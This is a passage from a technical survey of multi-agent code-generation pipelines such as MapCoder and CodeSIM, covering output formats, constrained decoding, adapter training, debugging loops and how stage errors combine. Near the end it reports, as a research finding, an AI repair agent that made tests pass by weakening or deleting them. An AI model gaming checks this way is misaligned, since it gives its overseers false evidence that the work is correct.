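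Much of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and a second call converted the answer to the required format. Results improved statistically significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but token use roughly doubled. Letting the model reason privately before giving a formatted answer improved results in 43 comparisons and worsened them in 11. Three newer hosted models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano, lost almost nothing when prompted to use a format.

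Nguyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with ten open models. Reasoning inside JSON often did worse than free reasoning, but when the prompt and format were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. On a task that asks for the last letters of four names, constrained decoding added 2.8 to 5.8 points for six Qwen models that had already reasoned freely.

Most of that gain came from giving the decoder the rule that an answer has exactly four letters, and enforcing the format contributed less. A pipeline could use a similar rule for a confidence score between 0 and 100, but no such rule identifies a correct program. Both studies used simple schemas, and neither tested code.

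### Constraining the program itself

A decoder can enforce a programming language's rules as well as the message format. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder that rejects any token that would break TypeScript's syntax or type rules. They ran six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, with ten runs per setting.

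The constraint lowered the share of problems solved by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points at the lowest temperature. Qwen-2.5-32B lost the most, falling from 82.3% to 72.3% on HumanEval. Even the share of programs that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some constrained runs never finished.

This happens because the checker doesn't support all of TypeScript. In one HumanEval problem, the unconstrained model's program calls the function `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows. The checker reads from left to right and rejects a name it hasn't seen yet. The constrained model has already written "is", so it completes the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other runs, the forced choice made the model loop until it reached the time or token limit.

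The proof by Nguyen and colleagues excludes this case, in which the constraint rejects correct answers. The result reversed when Biagiola and colleagues used a grammar that covered the whole target language. For TOML, a simple configuration-file language, constrained decoding improved correctness by 2.5% with a 32B model and by up to 54% with a 2B model. Removing features from the grammar cut performance by up to 97%.

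A message between agents is much closer to TOML than to TypeScript, because a short grammar can describe every valid message. The evidence therefore supports constraining the tags but not the program inside them.

*Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) reports a more favourable result for code, with up to 7% better functional correctness on tasks that include C++ generation. It tested models that fill gaps or revise text in any order, whereas MapCoder and its successors use ordinary models that write from left to right. Its constraint was a grammar without type rules, which may have rejected fewer valid programs.

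### Training MapCoder-Lite

Training can improve the content of the replies as well as their format. Training examples are hard to find because public code datasets contain problems and solutions but no retrieval replies, plans or repairs. For MapCoder-Lite, Lee and colleagues generated about 8,700 such examples in three ways.

To create examples for the retrieval agent, two stronger models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, worked through coding problems, writing the output of every agent in the pipeline. The researchers ran each final program on the unit tests and kept the retrieval reply only if the program passed them all. This gave about 2,300 examples.

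For the debugging agent, the 7B model wrote the plan and the code. If the program failed, a strong model tried to repair it, and the researchers kept the repairs that passed. This gave about 4,200 examples, all starting from the 7B model's own faulty code.

For the **planning and coding agents**, they used a supervisor:

1. The 7B model runs retrieval, planning and coding on a problem that a strong model has solved.
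2. If the program fails, DeepSeek-V3 receives the problem, the algorithm description, the plan, the code and the test result.
3. It names the agent most responsible for the failure and writes feedback for that agent.
4. Only that agent redoes its output, with the feedback in its prompt.
5. If the revised program passes every test, the plan and code become training examples, about 1,100 for each agent.

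The training examples leave out the feedback, because the agent won't have it in normal use. They also contain only plans and programs that the 7B model wrote, so the model isn't trained to imitate reasoning beyond its ability.

The researchers then trained one LoRA adapter per role on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer computes with W + BA. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, is 32 here. A 3,584 × 3,584 matrix in this model has about 12.8 million weights, while its B and A together have 2 × 32 × 3,584, or about 229,000. Each role's adapter has 20.19 million weights in total, and all four together add about 1% to the model. The pipeline loads a single 7B model and switches adapters between agents.

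Lee and colleagues tested the training data on xCodeEval without the debugging agent:

| Data for the retrieval agent | Data for the planning and coding agents | pass@1 | Solved, of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.32% | 12 |
| Strong models, unfiltered | None | 16.04% | 17 |
| Strong models, valid format only | None | 16.98% | 18 |
| Strong models, final program passes | Strong models, final program passes | 18.87% | 20 |
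| Strong models, final program passes | Supervisor-corrected, final program passes | 22.64% | 24 |

The paper attributes its better results to filtering for passing programs instead of format. The table doesn't establish this, because its fourth row both changes the filter and trains two more agents. In a separate ablation, the pipeline with only the retrieval agent trained solved 17 problems before debugging, the same number as with unfiltered data in this table. If that agent was trained on the filtered examples, as seems likely, the filter made no visible difference for retrieval. The pipeline solved four more problems with the supervisor's examples than with the strong models' plans and programs, which is encouraging, but the test set is small.

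With all the weights trained, the pipeline solved 20 of the 106 problems (18.87%), compared with 24 when only adapters were trained. Full training also needed 45.69 GB of memory, compared with 15.35 GB for the adapters. The planning agent's error on unseen examples rose during full training, which suggests that it was memorising. The evidence for choosing rank 32 for the adapters is weaker. The pipeline solved 23 problems with rank 8 for all three agents and 18 with rank 64. Because the researchers chose the rank using the same 106 problems, the 24 solved with rank 32 may slightly overstate its accuracy.

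The full pipeline, including debugging, gave these results as the researchers trained more agents:

| Trained agents | Format failures | Solved, of 106 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 14 |
| Retrieval | 12 | 20 |
| Retrieval, planning | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieval, planning, coding | 0 | 26 |
| Retrieval, planning, debugging | 0 | 29 |
| All four | 0 | 30 |

Training the two agents that write XML was enough to remove the failures here, though one remained on HumanEval.

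Generating the data took about a week on two A100 GPUs, plus $20–30 for the DeepSeek API. The adapters work only with the model they were trained on, and another backbone may respond less well. With the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the same recipe solved 20 problems instead of 30. The published comparisons don't include constrained decoding or retries, which could have removed many of the same format failures without training.

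Training models to produce well-formed output can lower their accuracy on other measures. When Biagiola and colleagues rewarded models only for programs that their type checker accepted, Gemma-2-2B wrote more type-correct programs, but its unconstrained score on HumanEval fell by 3.7 points. Checking the final program against tests, as MapCoder-Lite's data pipeline does, guards against this loss. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on JSON examples, which raised its score on the escaping task from 12.02% to 60.58% but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 95.91% to 89.46%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for partly correct JSON raised the escaping score more, to 69.86%, and lowered the mathematics score slightly less, to 90.90%.

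### Choosing for a small open model and a strong hosted one

Someone running MapCoder on Qwen2.5-7B on their own GPU can use constrained decoding because they control the decoder. The plans and programs can stay in plain text and fenced blocks, and the three-line grammar above is enough for the confidence score. For retrieval, the model could write its exemplars freely, and a second call could copy the descriptions, plans and tutorial, but not the programs, into tags under a grammar. That adds one call to a maximum of 19. Any reply that reaches the token limit needs a retry with a higher limit.

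These changes should remove nearly all the format failures, but by the previous section's estimate that would only bring the pipeline roughly level with direct prompting on xCodeEval, which isn't a good enough reason to run it on this model. With the four adapters, the pipeline solves 30 problems against 20 for direct prompting, so it becomes worthwhile if the user has enough problems to justify a week of data generation.

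With a strong hosted model, retries are probably enough. A MapCoder run with three exemplars includes four XML replies. Singh and colleagues measured a median schema compliance of 97.5% on text, and at that rate about 9.6% of runs would contain at least one bad XML reply (1 − 0.975⁴). Retrying each bad reply once would cut this to about 0.25%, if the retries were independent. At GPT-5.4's compliance rate of 99.97%, only about 0.12% of runs would contain a bad reply even without retries. The real failure rates may be higher because MapCoder's replies are longer.

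If the provider supports constrained JSON, the designer can use it for the confidence score and the short text fields, and keep the programs in fenced blocks. Constraints on other formats need testing first. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that GPT-5.4-nano lost 59.4 points on mathematics when the decoder enforced an XML grammar, because it wrote placeholder answers instead of doing the calculation. The model lost 2.7 points when the prompt specified the same XML without enforcement.

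## Debugging with test feedback

A program can be in a well-formed code block and still be wrong, so the pipeline runs it on the sample tests. If any fail, the pipeline sends the debugging agent a log with the failed inputs, the expected and actual outputs, and any error message. The agent rewrites the program until a version passes or the attempts run out.

In CodeSIM, Islam and colleagues prompt the model to trace the code line by line on a failed test, then write notes on the bug, and finally correct the program. They also include the warning, "Do not be overconfident that the generated code is correct. It is wrong." This is sound advice if the failed test is right, but if the test is wrong, the prompt pushes the model to change a correct program.

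How well a debugging loop works depends partly on how informative the error messages are. *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation* (Adnan, Xu and Kuhn, 2025) describes PyCapsule, in which one agent writes and repairs the code and an ordinary program turns raw error messages into short explanations. With a 7B backbone, removing those explanations lowered success rates by 9% on HumanEval and 12% on MBPP, where a failed test often produces only the word "AssertionError". The drop was 4% on BigCodeBench, whose tests already report what went wrong.

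Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, compared repair using only a pass-or-fail label with repair using the full details of the failed test. On 378 MBPP problems with extended tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 24 more problems after two rounds of repair with labels and 34 more with details. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 12 more with labels and 14 more with details, so the extra information helped the weaker model little.

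### Which errors a retry can fix

Crashes are the easiest errors to repair, because the error message usually shows the fault and the line. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four repair attempts per problem on HumanEval and on 257 MBPP problems. The models fixed about 77% of name errors, where the code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist. They fixed about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but returns the wrong answer.

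*ExecuGraph* (2026), by Deekshith, Prabha and colleagues, shows the same pattern in the errors that remain. It tested a single-agent loop with up to two retries on 30 textbook problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Syntax and runtime errors accounted for 63.8% of failed runs without retries and none with them. The loop still failed on five problems, apparently because three programs gave wrong answers and two broke the test environment's security rules.

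Some apparent debugging gains come from fixing the output format. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain in Arimbur's HumanEval runs, from 73.2% to 90.2%. Arimbur attributes the model's low starting score partly to reasoning text that interfered with extracting the code, so some of the gain could come from problems the model had already solved on its first attempt.

Agents can also fix small logic errors when a sample test exposes them. Mikhailov and colleagues describe a MARS run on a contest problem about the largest triangle with corners on the sides of a rectangle. The first specialist's program swapped the rectangle's height and width for two of the sides and failed the sample test. The specialist corrected the swap after receiving the test report. Another specialist later added 64-bit arithmetic, which prevents errors on large numbers that a small sample may not include.

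A wrong algorithm is much harder to repair. The log contains the right answers for a few inputs but no method for finding them, and the old program and plan in the prompt steer the model toward the old approach. For example, dynamic programming needs a table of stored answers, and more debugging attempts on the same plan don't supply it. In their manual review of harder problems, Islam and colleagues found that CodeSIM had trouble building this table.

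The loop also can't repair an error that the samples don't expose, since it stops as soon as the program passes them. The slow prime-factor solution to the fractions problem is an example. HumanEval-ET, which adds tests to the HumanEval problems, gives a rough idea of how common such errors are. With ChatGPT, three exemplars and five debugging attempts per plan, MapCoder solved 132 of the 164 problems under the original hidden tests and 115 under the extended ones. Some of the 17 extra failures may come from differences between runs, but most are probably programs with errors that the shorter test set missed.

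### Given tests and generated tests

If the samples are too few, the obvious remedy is to add more. Islam and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on HumanEval in two ways:

| Tests available to CodeSIM | pass@1 | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the problem statement | 86% | about 141 |
| Samples plus five real tests from HumanEval-ET | 89% | about 146 |
| Samples plus tests written by the model | 78% | about 128 |

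Debugging with the real tests solved about five more problems. This gain may be slightly inflated, because HumanEval-ET extends HumanEval and some of the added tests could also be among the hidden ones. Adding the same tests improved MapCoder by only 1.5%.

The model-written tests reduced the number of solved problems by about 13, although Islam and colleagues tried to filter out bad tests. They prompted the model twice for five tests per problem and kept only the tests that appeared in both replies. This removes random errors, but a model that misreads the problem will probably misread it both times. In the "even digits" task, for example, a model that takes "digits" to mean "numbers" would expect 20, 22, 24 and 26 for the inputs 20 and 26, when the right answer is an empty list. The bad test would pass the filter, and the loop would then revise a correct program to match it.

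Islam and colleagues had already avoided generated tests in MapCoder for this reason. They attribute 8% of the older Reflexion method's failures on HumanEval and 15% on MBPP to wrong generated tests. If these shares refer to the ChatGPT runs, wrong tests caused Reflexion to fail about four problems on HumanEval and 16 on MBPP.

Their other argument is weaker. They connect incorrect tests to the 26.3% fall in Reflexion's HumanEval score, from 91.0% to 67.1%, when ChatGPT replaced GPT-4. But a less capable model also writes worse code. Direct prompting fell even further in the same comparison, from 80.1% to 48.1%, although the CodeSIM paper later reported 71.3% for direct prompting with ChatGPT.

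Repair based on generated tests does less harm on hard problems. Chen and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and found that such repair struggled on HumanEval and MBPP but showed some promise on contest problems from LiveCodeBench. To see how this can happen, suppose the tests reject 20% of correct programs and rewriting breaks half of those, while the tests catch 80% of faulty programs and rewriting fixes 30% of those. On an easy benchmark, where 90 of 100 first drafts are correct, repair would break nine programs and fix about two. On a hard one, where 30 are correct, it would break three and fix about 17.

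### When the loop runs on the scoring tests

Several repair studies, including Arimbur's, run the repair loop on the same tests that decide the final score. The model then gets feedback about its errors on the hidden tests, and the loop stops when those tests pass. Such scores are closer to pass@k with hints than to pass@1, and a pipeline limited to sample tests is unlikely to match them.

PyCapsule's first prompt doesn't include the benchmark's tests, but every failed run on them produces feedback for the next attempt. Adnan and colleagues report that PyCapsule with GPT-4 scores 96.5% on HumanEval and 96.3% on HumanEval-ET. MapCoder, whose loop uses only sample tests, fell from 93.9% on HumanEval to 82.9% on HumanEval-ET. HumanEval-ET's extra tests hardly affect PyCapsule's score, probably because its loop can repair the errors they expose. Its lead over MapCoder on HumanEval-ET is therefore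 poor evidence that PyCapsule is the better design.

Islam and colleagues left AgentCoder out of their comparison partly because its MBPP runs used all the test cases as public tests. They also couldn't reproduce its HumanEval results, reaching 56.7% with ChatGPT compared with the published 79.9%.

### Tracing the faulty program

CodeSIM's debugging agent works out the program's intermediate values by reasoning, without running the code. The predicted values can be wrong. LDB, or Large Language Model Debugger (Zhong, Wang and Shang, 2024), records them while the program runs:

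1. Split the program into basic blocks, which are runs of statements with one entry and one exit.
2. Run the program on a test input and record every variable after each block.
3. Have the model check each block against the task and rewrite the program where the values look wrong.

For the fractions program that skips the reduction to lowest terms, the record for 6/12 in base 10 would show q = 12 at the start of the division loop and q = 3 at the end. The plan reduces 6/12 to 1/2 before the loop starts, so q should have been 2 at that point. This locates the error at the start of the loop, whereas the ordinary log shows only that the program printed "Infinite" instead of "Finite".

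Islam and colleagues applied LDB as a second pass to HumanEval programs that three methods had written with GPT-4o:

| Method that wrote the program | Before LDB | LDB with ChatGPT | LDB with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 88.0% | 89.6% | 94.5% |
| MapCoder | 90.2% | 92.1% | 91.5% |
| CodeSIM | 95.1% | 96.3% | 97.6% |

CodeSIM gained four problems with GPT-4o, rising from 156 to 160. If LDB used the same sample tests, it could only have helped on problems where CodeSIM had used up its attempts without passing them, since the other programs had already passed. Reflexion gained the most, about 11 problems, as expected given that it left more failures to fix. MapCoder solved one more problem with the weaker ChatGPT as the debugger than with GPT-4o.

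Execution traces can also help when generated tests have wrong expected outputs. Chen and colleagues had models judge a program only from its intermediate values on a test's input, so a wrong expected output couldn't mislead the models. They report promising improvements on both basic and contest problems. The model still has to know what the values should be, so a misreading of the problem could go uncorrected.

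### Rejecting a repair that makes things worse

In MapCoder and CodeSIM, each new version replaces the last, even if it passes fewer sample tests. When a specialist in MARS repairs its own draft, the pipeline accepts the repair only if it compiles and passes at least as many public tests as the draft. Otherwise, the pipeline restores the draft.

Mikhailov and colleagues recorded 697 of these decisions:

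| Outcome | Share of decisions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist keeps the draft | 55.4% | 386 |
| Pipeline accepts the repair | 38.4% | 268 |
| Pipeline rejects the repair and restores the draft | 4.4% | 31 |
| Draft doesn't compile and the specialist doesn't repair it | 1.7% | 12 |

About one in ten proposed repairs failed the check. The figures don't show how many accepted repairs turned a wrong program into a right one, because a repair that passes the same number of tests as before is also accepted. The rule compares totals, so it would accept a repair that fixes the first sample and breaks the second.

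The check also applies only within one specialist's turn, so the next specialist can replace the code with a draft that passes fewer tests. The check does not catch a repair that still passes the samples but breaks the program on hidden inputs. That risk is greater in MARS than in MapCoder, because a MARS specialist can revise a program that already passes every sample. Such revisions can also fix errors that the samples miss, such as the missing 64-bit arithmetic.

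An earlier version of MARS, without test feedback, solved about 91 of the 165 CodeContests problems, while the full system solved 103. The full system also added subtask tracking and a final fixer for standard code. The fixer changed only one task, so almost all of the gain of about 12 must come from the tests and the tracking, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Diminishing returns

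Most of the gain from repair comes in the first two rounds. Arimbur puts their share at 76–95% of the total gain from four rounds, as these examples illustrate:

| Model and benchmark | First draft | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HumanEval | 67.1% | 73.2% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, HumanEval | 86.6% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MBPP | 55.6% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 71.6% |
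| Llama 3.3 70B, MBPP | 67.7% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 90.7% |

Even the 8-billion-parameter model improved on both benchmarks. This differs from earlier research on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which weaker models often gained nothing from repair or got worse. Arimbur's gains are larger than they would be in a pipeline because the feedback came from the tests used for scoring, but gains also shrink with further attempts when the feedback comes from sample tests. On HumanEval with three exemplars, MapCoder solved 103 problems without debugging, 126 with three attempts per plan and 132 with five.

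To compare rounds fairly, Adnan and colleagues divide the number of problems solved at each attempt by the number still unsolved before it:

I_i = S_i / N_i

In the table's last row, Llama 3.3 70B had 83 unsolved problems after its first draft. It then solved 48, 8, 1 and 2 of them in successive debugging rounds, which is 58%, 23%, 4% and 8% of the problems left before each round. Adnan and colleagues found that GPT-4 was making almost no further gains by the third attempt, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still made useful repairs on the fifth.

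Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, fit these rates to an exponential curve:

E(t) = E₀ e^(−λt)

The curve E(t) = E₀e^(−λt) models how the success rate falls with repeated debugging, where E₀ is the first draft's success rate, t is the number of debugging attempts and λ is the speed of decay. The number of attempts needed for the rate to fall by θ percent is ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ, rounded up. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B had λ = 1.11, so each attempt succeeded about a third as often as the previous one, and the rate had fallen by at least 80% after two attempts. Qwen2.5-Coder had λ = 0.46 and took four. The curve fitted most of the 18 models well but fitted GPT-4 poorly. It could not be fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved all 164 problems essentially within two attempts.

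Adnan and Kuhn conclude that most models lose 60–80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, but the success rate could fall this way without any such loss. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 80 problems on every attempt and can never solve another 20. It solves 72 on the first draft, about 7 of the remaining 28 (26%) on the second attempt, and fewer than 1 of the remaining 21 or so (3%) on the third. The rate falls because a smaller share of the remaining problems is solvable each time, even though the model's ability hasn't changed.

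### Starting again

Having the model start over is a better test of whether repair gets stuck. Adnan and Kuhn gave each model six attempts in total. In the restart runs, they cleared the conversation when the fitted curve had fallen by 50% or 80%, so the model wrote a new program from the problem statement alone. The table gives the number of HumanEval problems solved, out of 164.

| Model | No restart | Restart at 50% | Restart at 80% |
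|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma 7B | 109 | 118 | 115 |
| Codestral 22B | 146 | 145 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 138 | 151 | 148 |
| Devstral 24B | 155 | 154 | 156 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 135 | 142 | 140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 | 135 | 134 |
| Mistral Instruct | 89 | 103 | 94 |
| Phi-4 14B | 153 | 154 | 158 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | about 154 | 156 | 155 |

Restarting after an 80% fall helped all nine models, by about six problems on average, with no extra attempts. This is reasonable evidence that old attempts in the prompt hold a model back. Whether the curve picks the best moment is less clear, because Adnan and Kuhn did not compare it with a fixed rule, such as restarting after two failures. They also calculated the restart points from the same 164 problems, and again used the scoring tests to decide when to stop.

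MapCoder and CodeSIM already restart in a limited way by dropping a failed plan and moving to another. On contest problems, they default to three debugging attempts per plan, and the repair curves suggest that the third adds little. A pipeline with a fixed budget might do better with more plans and fewer repairs of each. But a restart, like a retry after a format failure, needs some randomness.

More repair can still help on hard problems. Mikhailov and colleagues attribute CodeSIM's lead over MARS on CodeContests to the limit of 45 debugging iterations that CodeSIM had per hard task. The high limit also gave CodeSIM more chances to change plans, so repair alone may not explain the lead.

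### Whether extra roles improve the loop

Deekshith and colleagues designed ExecuGraph so that they could switch its agents on and off. The full version has a planner, a code generator, a reviewer, an evaluator that runs the tests, an optimizer and an explainer, and allows up to two retries. The reviewer only gives advice, because in early development a confidently wrong reviewer blocked correct programs. The simplest version with feedback keeps only the generator and the evaluator.

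On the 30 textbook problems, a single attempt scored 73.3%, the simple retry loop 83.3% and the full pipeline 76.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the order could be due to chance. The simple loop averaged 1.5 model calls and 507 tokens per problem, compared with 5.1 calls and 3,715 tokens for the full pipeline.

| Version of the full pipeline | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| All agents, two retries | 76.7% |
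| No retries | 73.3% |
| No planner | 80.0% |
| No reviewer | 76.7% |
| No optimizer | 76.7% |
| With retrieval added | 76.7% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points here, so no change in the table exceeds one problem. Differences this small can't be used to rank the agents, but the ablation gives no sign that the reviewer or optimizer helped. Deekshith and colleagues suggest that a 7B planner sometimes chooses a plausible but wrong strategy and misleads the generator. Planning did help MapCoder with ChatGPT, although there too removing the debugging agent did more harm than removing the planner.

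## How errors at separate stages combine

If a pipeline solves a problem only when every stage succeeds, its accuracy is a product of success rates. Each rate covers only the runs that got through the earlier stages:

P(solved) = P(messages readable) × P(plan right | messages readable) × P(program right | plan right)

If each of the three stages succeeds 90% of the time when any earlier stages have succeeded, the pipeline solves 0.9³, or about 73%, of its problems.

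The same product can be used in reverse, to calculate stage rates from counts of failures. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* assigns each failed run to one main stage. Codex and Claude Code, both running the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, resolved almost the same share of issues but failed at different stages. The planning rates in this table come from the runs not covered by the published figures.

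| Stage | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement understood | 73.6% | 59.5% |
| Plan right, given the requirement | 87.5% | 78.5% |
| Code right, given the plan | 62.9% | 84.2% |
| Issues resolved | 40.5% | 39.3% |

Perfect coding would raise Codex to 64.4% and Claude Code only to 46.7%. The final scores alone give no hint of this.

Pipelines such as MapCoder also recover from errors, which a plain product leaves out. Let q be the chance that a plan is right, c the chance that the first program from a right plan is right, and d the chance that debugging repairs it if not. One plan then succeeds with probability

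s = q × [c + (1 − c) × d]

This treats a wrong plan as hopeless, although a strong coding agent sometimes works around one. If q = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, then s = 0.56. The gain from trying three plans depends heavily on how their errors are related:

| Assumption | Solved |
|---|---|
| One plan | 56% |
| Three independent plans | 91% |
| Three independent plans, but the sample tests accept a fifth of the wrong final programs | 83% |
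| Three plans that are either all right or all wrong | 69% |

MapCoder probably falls between the independent and all-or-nothing cases, because each of its plans starts from a different exemplar but all of them share one algorithm label and one tutorial.

### Format failures over many calls

MapCoder averaged 23 calls per problem with ChatGPT on CodeContests. If each reply parses 99% of the time, failures are independent, and one unreadable reply ends the run, then about 79% of runs (0.99²³) finish without a parsing failure. At 99.9% per call, about 98% do. With a 99% parse rate, allowing one independent retry per call cuts the failure rate per call to 0.01%, and 99.8% of runs finish without a parsing failure.

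A format error in most of MapCoder's replies does not end the run. With three exemplars, only four replies have to be valid XML. If each is independently valid 99% of the time, all four are valid about 96% of the time (0.99⁴). An unreadable program usually just uses up a debugging attempt.

The failures aren't independent either, because some problems need longer or more awkward replies. Suppose each reply fails to parse 10% of the time on one problem in ten, and never on the others. The average parse rate is still 99%, but about 91% of 23-call runs are now clean because the failures are concentrated in a few problems. Retries help less, though. With one retry per bad reply, about 98% of runs are clean, and the 2% failure rate is roughly ten times what it would be under independence.

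*Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Hyukjoo Lee, 2026) describes a more extreme industrial case, in which five agents find features in a web application, write tests for them and repair the tests that fail. In 113 of 300 consecutive reports, the coding agent produced no code that the pipeline could extract, even though the planning agent had written plausible scenarios. These 113 reports were consecutive, and each used all 16 retries. Independent attempts would have had to fail about 94% of the time to exhaust the retries that often, yet the other 187 reports all had an executable test file. Lee suspects that something in the pipeline's accumulated state caused the streak, in which case a retry from the same state would meet the same fault.

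*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) develops a mathematical theory of such networks and lists shared training data and shared inputs among the reasons that agents fail together. Both reasons apply to a pipeline whose agents all use the same language model. The theory covers missing messages but not confidently wrong ones. In MapCoder, a parser catches a missing field, but nothing catches a wrong algorithm label, so a model that includes only format failures will overestimate reliability.

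Errors can also appear to be fixed when they aren't. In Lee's system, only one of ten groups of related tests passed at the first attempt and seven passed in the end, but the repair agent gained some of those passes by weakening or deleting tests. For example, it changed a check that a value equals 5 to one that accepts any nonzero value. MapCoder's debugging agent can't do this because the pipeline runs fixed sample tests that the agent can't edit.

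### Switching MapCoder's agents off

To test how MapCoder's stages interact, Islam and colleagues (2024) ran the pipeline on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, removing one or two agents at a time but always keeping the coding agent.

| Agents kept besides the coding agent | pass@1 | Problems solved, if 50 | Published "performance drop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, planning, debugging | 80% | 40 | – |
| Planning, debugging | 76% | 38 | 5.0% |
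| Retrieval, debugging | 70% | 35 | 12.5% |
| Debugging | 68% | 34 | 15.0% |
| Retrieval, planning | 66% | 33 | 17.5% |
| Retrieval | 62% | 31 | 22.5% |
| Planning | 52% | 26 | 35.0% |

All seven scores are even percentages, which again suggests a sample of 50 problems. If they were full-benchmark scores rounded to whole percentages, the chance of all seven being even would be only about 1 in 128. On 50 problems, the 4-point drop without retrieval is a difference of two problems.

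The published drops are relative to the full pipeline's 80%, so those 4 points appear as 5%. Islam and colleagues call planning the second most important agent after debugging because accuracy drops by an average of 16.7% in the three rows without it. But the three rows without retrieval average 18.3%, which would put retrieval second. The average is also a poor measure because it attributes the full loss to an agent even when another is missing too.

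Comparing pairs of rows avoids that double charge. This table gives the number of problems that each agent added, depending on which others were running:

| Agent added | Both others present | No retrieval | No planning | No debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 2 | – | 1 | 7 |
| Planning | 5 | 4 | – | 2 |
| Debugging | 7 | 12 | 4 | – |

The pipeline solved two fewer problems without retrieval, seven fewer without debugging, and 14 fewer without both. If each agent multiplied accuracy by a fixed factor, the pipeline without both would have scored 80% × 0.95 × 0.825, or about 63%, but it scored 52%. The two agents probably compensate for each other. Good exemplars from retrieval improve the first program, and debugging repairs many of the programs that would have gone wrong without them.

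Planning and debugging interact in the opposite way. The pipeline solved five fewer problems without planning, seven fewer without debugging, and nine fewer without either, which is less than the sum of 12. The plan helped more when the debugging agent was present, and that agent's prompt includes the plan.

The evidence for either pattern is weak. If ten of the 50 problems each had a 50% chance of being solved in every version, chance alone would typically shift a comparison of four scores by about three problems. The excess loss for retrieval and debugging is five problems, and the shortfall for planning and debugging is three.

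### When a better coder leaves less to debug

Lee and colleagues show the overlap in MapCoder-Lite more clearly, because they separately counted the problems solved with and without debugging. The table converts their xCodeEval counts into the model's factors, assuming that every format failure left the problem unsolved.

| Trained agents | Readable runs, of 106 | Solved without debugging | Solved by debugging, of the rest | Total solved |
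|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 11 of 77 (14%) | 3 of 66 (5%) | 14 |
| Retrieval | 94 | 17 of 94 (18%) | 3 of 77 (4%) | 20 |
| Retrieval, planning | 106 | 18 of 106 (17%) | 10 of 88 (11%) | 28 |
| Retrieval, planning, coding | 106 | 24 of 106 (23%) | 2 of 82 (2%) | 26 |
| Retrieval, planning, debugging | 106 | 17 of 106 (16%) | 12 of 89 (13%) | 29 |
| All four | 106 | 24 of 106 (23%) | 6 of 82 (7%) | 30 |

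With retrieval and planning already trained, training the coding agent raised the number of problems solved without debugging from 18 to 24. It also cut the number solved by debugging from ten to two, so end-to-end accuracy fell from 26.42% to 24.53%. Had the debugging agent still repaired 11% of the problems left unsolved, the pipeline would have solved 33, seven more than it did.

Lee and colleagues explain that stronger first programs often skip the debugging agent. When the coding agent improves, the problems it newly solves tend to be the easier ones it used to fail, which are also the ones that debugging can repair. If all six extra passes came from the ten problems that debugging used to repair, only four of those were left, and debugging repaired two. So the chance of repair, d, falls as the coding agent's c rises.

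That accounts for most of the shift but not for the net loss of two problems, which is small enough to be due to chance. The trained coding agent's remaining mistakes may also have been too hard for an untrained debugging agent to fix. Training the debugging agent as well brought its rescues back up from two to six.

Substitution may also work in the other direction. Training the debugging agent in place of the coding agent lowered the number of problems solved without debugging from 18 to 17, although the first program doesn't depend on the debugging agent. Perhaps the better debugging agent repaired a program from an early plan before the run reached a later plan whose program would have passed without debugging.

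Training the planning agent hardly changed the share of readable runs solved without debugging, but it nearly tripled the share fixed by debugging. This matches the MapCoder ablation, where adding a plan led to five more solved problems with debugging and two more without. The training also made 12 more runs readable, so the two groups of problems being compared differ slightly. Still, the same pattern appeared in two small experiments with different models, so a plan may help largely by guiding repairs.

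### What a message can lose

The stage model counts how often handoffs go wrong. An argument from information theory goes further and holds that a handoff can never help an ideal reader. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything that a single agent would see, and M a message that one agent writes from C for the next. M can reflect Y only through C, so

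I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable gives about another. A later agent that sees only M can't recover information that M omits.

An agent that holds C could write M for itself and then use the best possible method of answering from M. It would be right exactly as often as an agent given only M and using the same method. The lowest error achievable from C is therefore no higher than the lowest error achievable from M.

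The HumanEval task about removing duplicates shows how large such a loss can be. Suppose half of all tasks about duplicates require deleting every copy of a repeated number, the other half require keeping one copy, and the full task statement always makes clear which is meant. A plan that contains only "remove all duplicates" has lost one bit of information, so a coding agent that sees nothing else will be right at most half the time.

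The argument has three conditions, and MapCoder fails to meet them fully:

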